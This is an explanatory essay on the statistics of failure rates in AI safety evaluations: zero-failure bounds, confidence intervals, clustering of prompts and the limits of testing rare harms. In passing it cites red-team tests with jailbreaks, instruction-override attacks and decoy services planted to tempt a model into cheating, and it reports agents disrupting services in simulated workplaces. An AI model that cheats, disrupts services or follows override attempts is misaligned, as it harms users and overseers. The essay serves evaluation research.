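# Statistical confidence in failure rates reported from AI evaluations

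## What a reported failure rate is and how errors accumulate

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that it produces an output counted as a failure, given a stated method for choosing inputs, sampling outputs and grading them. Developers estimate such rates before they release a model and publish the estimates in technical documents called system cards. An entry may give the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely, or state that no harmful answer appeared in 1,000 attempts. Every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. Working out what these figures support is a statistical problem. The central result took its best-known form in 1983, in medicine, where doctors wanted to know what they could conclude from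 a surgical record or a drug trial with no bad outcomes.

### How testers arrive at the number

Testers first choose prompts, the inputs that the model receives, and then sample outputs. A language model draws its text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one draw and a harmful answer on the next. A grader, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether each output is a failure. The testers then divide the number of failures by the number of trials, where a trial can be one response, one prompt, or one whole campaign of attacks. The result is an estimate of the failure rate, which nobody observes directly.

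Each of these steps can change the reported rate even when the model stays the same. OpenAI built the main safety benchmark in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal responses, and ran the model without the additional safeguards used in the product. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Sampling also affects the rate. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test with 100 outputs for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Whether an output failed varied from draw to draw, and about 5.5% of outputs failed even at temperature zero, where a model should pick its most likely continuation every time.

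Graders are sometimes very consistent. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state of mind, human raters reviewed 360 safety cases, found 13 failures (3.61%) and disagreed once. But consistent graders can still be strict or lenient, and Kaur points out that a stricter judge, which flags borderline answers, raises the failure rate of an unchanged model.

The denominator causes the most confusion. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 lists four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%, on which the model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad responses among them. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which would interest users most because responses are what they receive.

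Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a simpler example, in which each trial is a single response to a single query in English. Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violated Anthropic's usage policy, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points, so the observed failure rate was 1.24%. A margin like this reflects sampling error, the chance variation in which prompts and outputs the testers drew. It does not cover grading mistakes or differences between the test prompts and what real users type.

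### What zero failures leave open

If a test of 1,000 trials produces no failures, the observed failure rate is zero, but a system that occasionally fails can also pass all 1,000 trials by luck. Calculating the probability of this requires assuming that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probabilities of the others. Trials are nearly independent when they use fresh responses to prompts drawn at random from a large pool, but not when the prompts are written from a handful of templates, because a model that fails on one prompt will often fail on others from the same template.

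If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, each passes with probability 1 − p, and all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in a thousand outputs has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. For a system that fails five times in a thousand the chance is 0.7%. Somewhere between the two lies the failure rate at which a clean result would have had a probability of exactly 5%, and the upper bound is the solution of

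(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 the answer is 0.30%. Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean test less than one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. This shortcut is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in a paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

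In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the complication rate ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They also showed that the rule is a good approximation in small samples. With 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

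Some AI papers now report an upper bound on the failure rate when they observe no failures. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) covers 604 cases in which language models translated ordinary language into a formal engineering notation, with automatic checks and repeated correction. All 604 ended without errors. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but only for the mixture of four models it tested. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) explains why safety is an upper bound and not a zero count. Its test of an evaluation method recorded no false alarms over 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false alarm rate. Dividing the same data into 54 smaller units lowers the bound to 5.4%, but the paper presents this figure only as a description. That caution is right because the lower bound would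 be valid only if the 54 units were independent.

At a failure rate of 0.30%, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. That is the highest number consistent with the clean test of 1,000 at this level of confidence, and it is a poor prediction of the actual number. The data fit a true rate of zero just as well. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the Clopper-Pearson method, the standard one for exact intervals, gives a lower bound of zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output.

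People who want a single number sometimes estimate the rate as 1/(n + 1), as if the next trial would be the first failure. Scholz (2007) calculated in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* that this estimate has a confidence level of about 63% when used as an upper bound. The upper limit also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. The 0.30% is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each end, which raises the upper limit for the same failure-free test to 0.37%.

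### What "95% confidence" means

A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions. A 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure does so. If many testers each ran an independent test and computed a bound in this way, at least 95% of their bounds would lie above the true failure rate. Any one bound either does or does not, and the tester cannot tell which. Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, say it is a common error to believe that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth. They add that even the long-run 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. This misinterpretation of particular intervals persists. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence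 intervals*, found a 1999 study that presented a statement about where the true mean "is likely to reside" as the correct interpretation.

Assigning a probability to the failure rate itself requires a prior distribution, which states how plausible each rate was before the test. When the test finds no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior based on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% and a judgement that the new agent's risk is 95% certain to be under 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, they are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, about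 a sixteenth of the first figure. Even priors that statisticians regard as neutral give upper limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8% in this example.

They advise using what is known and being candid about it. An AI developer with a long record for an earlier model can build a prior from that record, but the conclusion then depends on how closely the new model resembles the old one, and the clean test does little to check that.

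### Failures over many uses

Scholz distinguishes two risks in an upper bound on a failure rate. One is p, the chance that a future use goes wrong. The other is the chance that the bound is wrong because the test happened to go well. The first risk accumulates over uses of the system, and the second accumulates over published claims.

Take uses first. If N uses are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure is given by the product formula,

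1 − (1 − p)^N.

The union bound is a simpler rule. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of at least one failure in N uses is at most Np. With two uses, adding the probabilities double-counts the case where both fail, so the sum can't be less than the true probability. This is true however the uses are related, and the argument extends to any number of them.

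OpenAI reports 99.99% robustness for GPT-6 Astra in automated tests where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, which is a failure rate of 10^-4. Over 1,000 attempts, the product formula gives a 9.5% chance of at least one failure and the union bound gives 10%. Over 10,000 attempts, the product formula gives 63%, while the union bound gives 100%, which is uninformative. The two agree closely when Np is small.

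How far the true chance of any failure can depart from the product formula depends on how failures cluster. If one hidden flaw makes either all 10,000 attempts fail or none, the chance of seeing any failure is only one in 10,000. If no two failures could occur together, the union bound would be exact. The average number of failures is Np = 1 in both cases. The figure of 3,000 in a million is also an average, so it holds for future uses however they are related, provided that each has a failure rate of 0.30%.

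Developers can also measure directly how errors accumulate. In its tests with attackers who adjust to the model's answers, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, and plots the result against n. Attempts that build on one another are not independent, so the product formula cannot be relied on to describe them.

### Wrong claims over many intervals

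System cards usually make more than one claim. A table might list twenty categories of harm, each with no failures in 1,000 trials and a 95% upper bound of 0.30% on the failure rate. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the twenty tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The union bound adds the twenty 5% chances and gives an upper limit of 100%, which is uninformative.

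The 64% is the worst-case chance that at least one of the twenty bounds is wrong, not the chance of a harmful output. Scholz shows that the exact bound is always correct when the true failure rate is below the smallest bound the test could return, here 0.30%. If all twenty categories have rates below that, all twenty bounds are correct. Only categories that fail more often can have wrong bounds, and those are the ones a reader would most want to know about.

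The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With twenty categories and 5% for the whole table, each bound gets 0.25%, so each needs a confidence of 99.75%. By the union bound, the chance of any error in the table is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. The price appears in the zero-failure equation, where 0.05 becomes 0.0025:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.0025, which gives p = 0.60%.

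The bound doubles, from 0.30% to 0.60%. Getting back to 0.30% would take 2,000 clean trials in each category. With the original number of trials, a table of a hundred categories would have a bound of only 0.76%, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of claims.

*PresenceBench* uses a related method, the Holm adjustment, which applies the same idea in steps. One version of the system had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, and the plain version had 1 in 72. Before adjustment, the comparison has a p-value of 0.116, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two versions were equally safe. Adjusting for the study's other safety comparisons raises the p-value to 0.579. Even the unadjusted value is too high to establish a difference, and the paper treats the result as a hypothesis for later work.

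Bonferroni holds whether or not the categories are related, because it relies on the union bound. The 64% and the product formula both require the categories to be independent. The zero-failure bound requires the trials within a category to be independent, as does every other interval based on the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in n independent trials with the same failure rate. If the 1,000 trials in a category were really 100 prompts with ten near-identical responses to each, they would carry about as much information as 100 independent trials. The bound would then be 3%, ten times the published figure, and dividing the error among twenty categories would not correct this.

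Researchers conclude from this arithmetic that failure rates are ordinary measurements, that a test record with no failures cannot rule out rare harms, that testers can forecast rare failures from small samples, and that they can set limits on reusing a test. They disagree about what counts as one trial, how small failures combine over many outputs, and how adaptive red-teaming, in which attackers choose each attempt based on earlier results, affects the independence of trials.

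## The case for treating failure rates as ordinary measurements

Statisticians have estimated proportions from samples for about a century, in opinion polls, drug trials and factory inspections. Many researchers who study AI evaluations regard a model's failure rate as another such proportion. In their view, an evaluation is an experiment, its sampling error follows known formulas, and a rate with a properly calculated interval is informative even when the interval is wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the founding statement of this position. Miller, who works at Anthropic, observed that developers tended to print the highest score in bold, often without testing whether chance could explain the lead.

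### Prompts as a sample

Miller assumes that the questions in an evaluation are drawn at random from a much larger population of possible questions, which nobody sees in full. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population the "question universe". The aim is to estimate the average over that universe, because the particular questions in the test matter little in themselves. In a safety test, the questions are prompts, and the average is the failure rate over all prompts of the kind the testers set out to cover.

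Suppose that n prompts are independent draws, that the model answers each one once, and that a share p̂ of the answers are failures. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a failure rate, called the Wald interval, therefore runs from p̂ − 1.96 SE to p̂ + 1.96 SE, where p̂ is the observed rate and SE is its standard error. If 40 of 2,000 prompts lead to a failure, the rate is 2% and the interval is 1.4% to 2.6%. The whole interval is below 5%, which is clear evidence that the model fails on fewer than one such prompt in twenty.

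The weak point is the population, because testers almost never draw prompts at random from everything that people might type. They write the prompts, collect them from users or generate them with another model. Kaur compared the wording of two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers type, but no large public collection of attack traffic exists to check this.

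The right width for an interval also depends on whether readers care about the prompts in the test or about new ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from coding tests in which models attempted each problem several times. An interval that treated all the attempts as independent was too wide by a factor of about two for the fixed set of problems, and too narrow by about the same factor for new problems. The choice of test problems adds uncertainty only when the results are applied to new problems, and extra attempts at the old ones do not reduce that uncertainty.

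Defenders of the measurement view can accept both points. A poll of registered voters is accurate about registered voters, but using it to predict turnout requires further assumptions. Similarly, a failure rate on a clearly described set of prompts measures something real, but using it to predict failures in deployment requires separate evidence.

### How far repeated sampling helps

Because a model's output varies from draw to draw, testers often sample each prompt several times. Miller works out what this buys by splitting the score on prompt i into two parts, s_i = x_i + ε_i. For a failure rate, x_i is the probability that the model fails on that prompt, and ε_i is the luck of the particular draw, with variance σ_i². If testers sample each of n prompts K times and average the results, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

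(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n.

Var(x) measures how much the failure probability differs between prompts, and E[σ²] is the average variance within a prompt. Sampling each prompt more times reduces only the within-prompt part, while adding prompts reduces both. In Miller's worked example, where the x_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Going from one sample per prompt to two cuts the total variance by a third, going to four cuts it by half, and no number of samples per prompt can cut it by more than two thirds.

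When each output either fails or passes, the variance between prompts, Var(x), and the average variance within prompts add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. The value of sampling each prompt more than once depends on how that total divides between the two. For example, a test might use 1,000 prompts, with ten outputs each, on a model that fails 1% of the time. If every prompt has the same 1% risk, Var(x) is zero and the 10,000 outputs are as informative as 10,000 independent trials. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the nine extra outputs per prompt add no information.

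Real failures can be concentrated in a smaller share of prompts than one might expect. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, on 5,694 prompts. With five outputs per prompt, 84 prompts produced at least one unsafe output. In a separate run with 150 outputs per prompt, 290 did. The share of unsafe outputs was 0.63% both times. If every prompt had carried the same risk, about 3,500 prompts would have produced an unsafe output in the larger run. Instead, the failures came from about 5% of the prompts, which failed roughly one time in eight on average. After 150 outputs per prompt, almost all the remaining uncertainty about the overall rate comes from the choice of prompts.

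Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. In a true-or-false test, a prompt that the model gets wrong one time in ten would appear to be always right at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature can also move variance into Var(x), the part that repetition cannot reduce. In one of Miller's examples, Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

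### Intervals when failures are few

The Wald interval breaks down when a test finds few failures. With no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. With one, two or three failures, the lower end of the interval falls below zero in all but the smallest tests. Other methods avoid both problems. For a test with one failure in 100 independent trials, the 95% intervals are as follows.

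| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.95% | 2.95% |
| Wilson | 0.18% | 5.45% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.03% | 5.45% |
| Bayesian beta, uniform prior | 0.24% | 5.39% |

The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate p̂. It contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Clopper-Pearson replaces the bell curve with exact binomial probabilities. It keeps every rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one and a count at least as low each have a probability of at least 2.5%. The Bayesian method starts from a prior that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%. The three methods rest on different reasoning but all give an upper limit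 of about 5.4%, while the Wald upper limit is only slightly more than half of that.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated confidence even in the smallest datasets. The Clopper-Pearson intervals were conservative and wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, and both take a line or two of code.

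The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over success rates of every size, and it understates the problem for released models, whose failure rates tend to be close to zero. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 trials has a 37% chance of finding no failures, in which case the Wald interval excludes the true rate, so its actual coverage is only about 63%. Larger tests can have the same problem because coverage depends on the expected number of failures, which is still only one if a model that fails once in 10,000 outputs is tested 10,000 times.

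The bootstrap, another popular method, repeatedly redraws trials from the observed results and measures how much the average varies. It has the same defect, since redrawing from a sample without failures never produces a failure. In simulations with 15 pass-or-fail trials, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports coverage of 69.4% for the bootstrap and 95.6% for Wilson. With 100 trials, the figures are 91.4% and 94.6%. On data from real evaluations, the bootstrap's coverage with 15 trials was higher, at 85.5%.

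Miller recommended the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions and considered the bootstrap mostly unnecessary. Bowyer and colleagues agree that evaluations need error bars and accept the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They object that the most carefully built tests are often small, because expert questions and long tasks are expensive. Their argument is stronger for safety tests than their headline figure suggests, because even a large test can contain only two failures.

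### Three runs in ten against six in ten

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results in 2026 in which AI agents completed 3 of 10 runs in one set and 6 of 10 in another. If the runs are independent, the Clopper-Pearson intervals are 7% to 65% for the first set and 26% to 88% for the second.

Overlapping intervals do not settle whether two rates differ, so statisticians test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test holds the total fixed at nine completed runs in twenty and calculates how often randomly dividing the runs into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. This would happen 37% of the time, so the counts are quite compatible with equal true rates.

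Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is overly cautious in small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. With uniform priors, the same counts give a probability of about 90% that the second set's true rate is higher. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.37, because the second set can be the better guess for the higher rate even when there are too few runs to rule out chance. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, each set would need between 40 and 50 runs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

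Planning of this sort is one of Miller's main recommendations, and it calls for many prompts when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because some prompts are hard for every model and their difficulty cancels out when the scores are subtracted. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 in the question scores of leading models on popular evaluations. If the correlation is 0.5 and both models' scores have the same variance, using the same prompts halves the variance of the difference. It is less clear whether rare safety failures are as strongly correlated between models.

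### Prompts that fail together

All of the intervals above assume independent trials. Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people in each household or village, and they corrected for it with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. If ρ is 0, every trial counts in full, and if ρ is 1, each cluster counts once. Even a weak correlation has a large effect when clusters are big. In one of Kaur's examples, templates with 25 prompts each and a ρ of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are worth about 294.

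Repeated sampling is a special case in which the K outputs from one prompt form a cluster. Here ρ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, Var(x)/(p(1 − p)). Substituting this into Miller's variance formula gives p(1 − p)(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/(nK), which is the variance for nK independent trials multiplied by the design effect.

Testers can also estimate the correction from the results themselves. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of trials in the same cluster, which is positive when both did better than average or both did worse:

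SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here n is the total number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. Miller calculated the clustered standard error for Anthropic models on two reading tests. Accounting for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but by only 10% on RACE-H. Testers therefore have to measure the correlation within clusters to know how much clustering matters.

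*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the theory by drawing many tests of 100 problems each from a large pool of mathematics problems. The problems came from templates, each with variants that changed the details. The standard deviation of the score across tests was 2.65 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval, which ignores templates, was about as wide as with 100 but contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the effective sample size was about 13.

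The results for coding tasks were quite different. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, differences between projects typically accounted for only 3.4% of the variance. Forty tasks from just two projects still gave about as much statistical precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. Both benchmarks measure capability and have success rates well above zero, and neither shows how strongly safety failures cluster.

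The clustered standard error is unreliable when a test has few clusters, because it estimates the differences between clusters from those clusters alone. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, which works on the same principle. With ten templates, its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench, when all forty tasks came from one project, the equivalent method's intervals never covered it. Estimating ρ beforehand, from other questions or earlier models' results, and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect restored coverage to 93–98% in the clustered mathematics tests. This correction was less reliable for the probability of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%.

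For rare failures, the design effect is only approximate, and the beta-binomial model is more accurate. It gives each template its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats outputs from the same template as independent once that probability is fixed. With 100 prompts from ten templates, an average failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.1, the chance of a test with no failures is 50% under the beta-binomial model. Ignoring the templates gives 37%, which is too low, and putting the effective sample size of 53 into the binomial formula gives 59%, which is too high. Kaur therefore recommends that testers report the exact interval for the raw counts alongside one from a beta-binomial or similar model.

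In clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian beta-binomial analysis reached the stated coverage at every sample size. The Wald interval and its clustered version both fell short in small samples. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the model it assumes, although the researchers also tried mismatched priors.

### Counts and intervals in system cards

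These methods all require counts, which the 2023 Claude 2 card gives for prompts but not for responses. For the card's four failures among 328 prompts, Kaur gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The Wald interval would have been 0.03% to 2.41%. The failure rate for responses can only be narrowed to a range. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was bad, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, a rate between 0.24% and 1.22%. The card describes clustering only in words, noting that one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples.

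Kaur then reviewed nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in them came with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none came with the information about correlation that a reader would need to interpret it. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it does not cover the latest cards because the documents date from 2023 to May 2025.

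A margin of error can partly make up for a missing denominator if readers know what it means. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives harmless response rates of 98.45% ± 0.46% in standard mode and 99.06% ± 0.36% in extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it answers. Someone who has only the table cannot tell whether these margins are 95% Wald intervals or single standard errors. If they are 95% intervals, they imply about 2,770 independent responses in each mode, and the 0.61-point difference is just statistically significant in a test that treats the modes as separate samples. If they are standard errors, they imply about 720 responses in each mode, and the difference could easily be chance.

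The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, is more explicit in places. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also gives the size of an outside benchmark of attacks hidden in web pages and files (1,810 cases) and says that one small decline in a test with images is not statistically significant. Astra did not attack two decoy services planted in a hacking test to tempt it into cheating, but OpenAI warns that this does not show the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

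The card reports other results only as percentages. In simulated workplaces, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, and in 0.3% of runs with them. The table gives no run counts, so readers can't tell whether the instructions made the model slightly worse. A rate of 0.3% could mean one failure in 300 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. It could also mean 30 failures in 10,000 runs, which, compared with none, would be overwhelming evidence of a real effect.

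*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, concludes that the statistical tools already exist but that developers have adopted them unevenly. Publishing the missing counts would take little work because, as Kaur notes, a laboratory already has the numerator, the denominator and the number of outputs per prompt when it runs the test.

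## The case that a clean record cannot rule out rare harms

When a failure would be catastrophic, the acceptable failure rate can be so low that no practical test could confirm it, even with complete counts. Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. By the rule of three, each tenfold reduction in the upper bound on the failure rate takes ten times as many trials without a failure. Many reliability engineers and some AI researchers conclude that test records alone cannot rule out the rarest harms.

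### Software that must almost never fail

The best-known target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is not excessive. If a critical system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

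Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to confirm a very low failure rate. Suppose a program's probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^-9. At that limit, if failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is 10/10^-9, or 10^10 hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy running, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

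Testing can still take impractically long when engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, a method they had hoped would save time. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs which cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and removing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold.

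Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence at very low failure rates, because measuring how often versions fail together would take as long as testing a single very reliable program.

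Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a period without failures implies about the future. If all constant failure rates are equally plausible beforehand, then after t₀ hours without a failure the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The record therefore has a 50% chance of doubling, however long it is. By the equivalent calculation for prompts, a model that has passed 1,000 trials has a 50% chance of passing the next 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of passing the next million.

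A more favourable prior raises these chances, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of their examples, a program is required to have a median time to failure of a million hours and has run for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it meets the requirement, an observer must have believed from the start that it had nearly a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. A good track record for the development method helps only a little. If the method has succeeded in all ten previous projects and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it fails on the next one is still 1/12.

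These results depend on how fast testers can work compared with how often people use the system. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could check a system against the aviation target in an expected 16 days if it receives one input a month and they can run each input in a tenth of a second. Developers can test language models quickly too, but millions of people use them. To keep the chance of any failure in a million independent uses to 1%, a model would need a failure rate of about 10^-8 per use, and confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million clean trials.

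Some engineers are less pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, holds that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that they never meant their earlier article to set a fixed numerical limit. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but they warn that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is sound and whether the "oracle", which decides if an output is correct, can be trusted.

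If the grader in an AI evaluation catches only half of all failures, a clean test of n trials supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6/n instead of 3/n. If the grader always misses one kind of harm, no number of clean trials can put an upper bound on the rate of that harm.

The engineers usually dealt with this problem by requiring less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety case could never assume that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

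### How far a clean test should change beliefs

Kaur's July 2026 preprint applies this reasoning to fixed sets of prompts. It compares the hypothesis that a model's failure rate has an elevated value, p_u, with the hypothesis that it has a lower, acceptable value, p_s = r × p_u. Most of the examples use r = 0.5, because a halved failure rate is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.

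If the n trials are independent, a model with the elevated rate passes all of them with probability (1 − p_u)^n, and a model with the acceptable rate does so with probability (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of the elevated rate before the test by Λ gives the odds after it. If Λ is 1, the test leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer Λ is to 0, the stronger the evidence of safety. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds.

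If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives Λ = 0.073, or 3.8 bits. Someone who started with even odds would then give the elevated rate a probability of 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, the same result gives Λ = 0.974, or 0.04 bits, and that person's probability would fall only to 49%.

When rates are small, the natural logarithm of Λ is close to −n × p_u × (1 − r). Requiring Λ to be no higher than some threshold τ therefore gives the sample size

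n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)].

The number of prompts grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, as Kaur's figures for r = 0.5 show.

| Elevated failure rate | Chance of passing 520 trials | Evidence from passing 520 trials | Clean trials needed to halve the odds | Clean trials needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 138 | 915 |
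| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.38 bits | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.04 bits | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.004 bits | 138,629 | 921,028 |

A false certification occurs when a test shows no failures although the model's true failure rate is above the acceptable level. A model that fails once in a thousand outputs will show no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

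The 59% is the chance that a model with this failure rate passes. The chance that a passing model has this failure rate is different, because it also depends on how often safer models pass. A model with half the failure rate passes 77% of the time. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%.

Testers can afford only a limited number of trials, N. Putting N into the sample-size formula and solving for the rate gives a boundary below which a clean result cannot reach the threshold:

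p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

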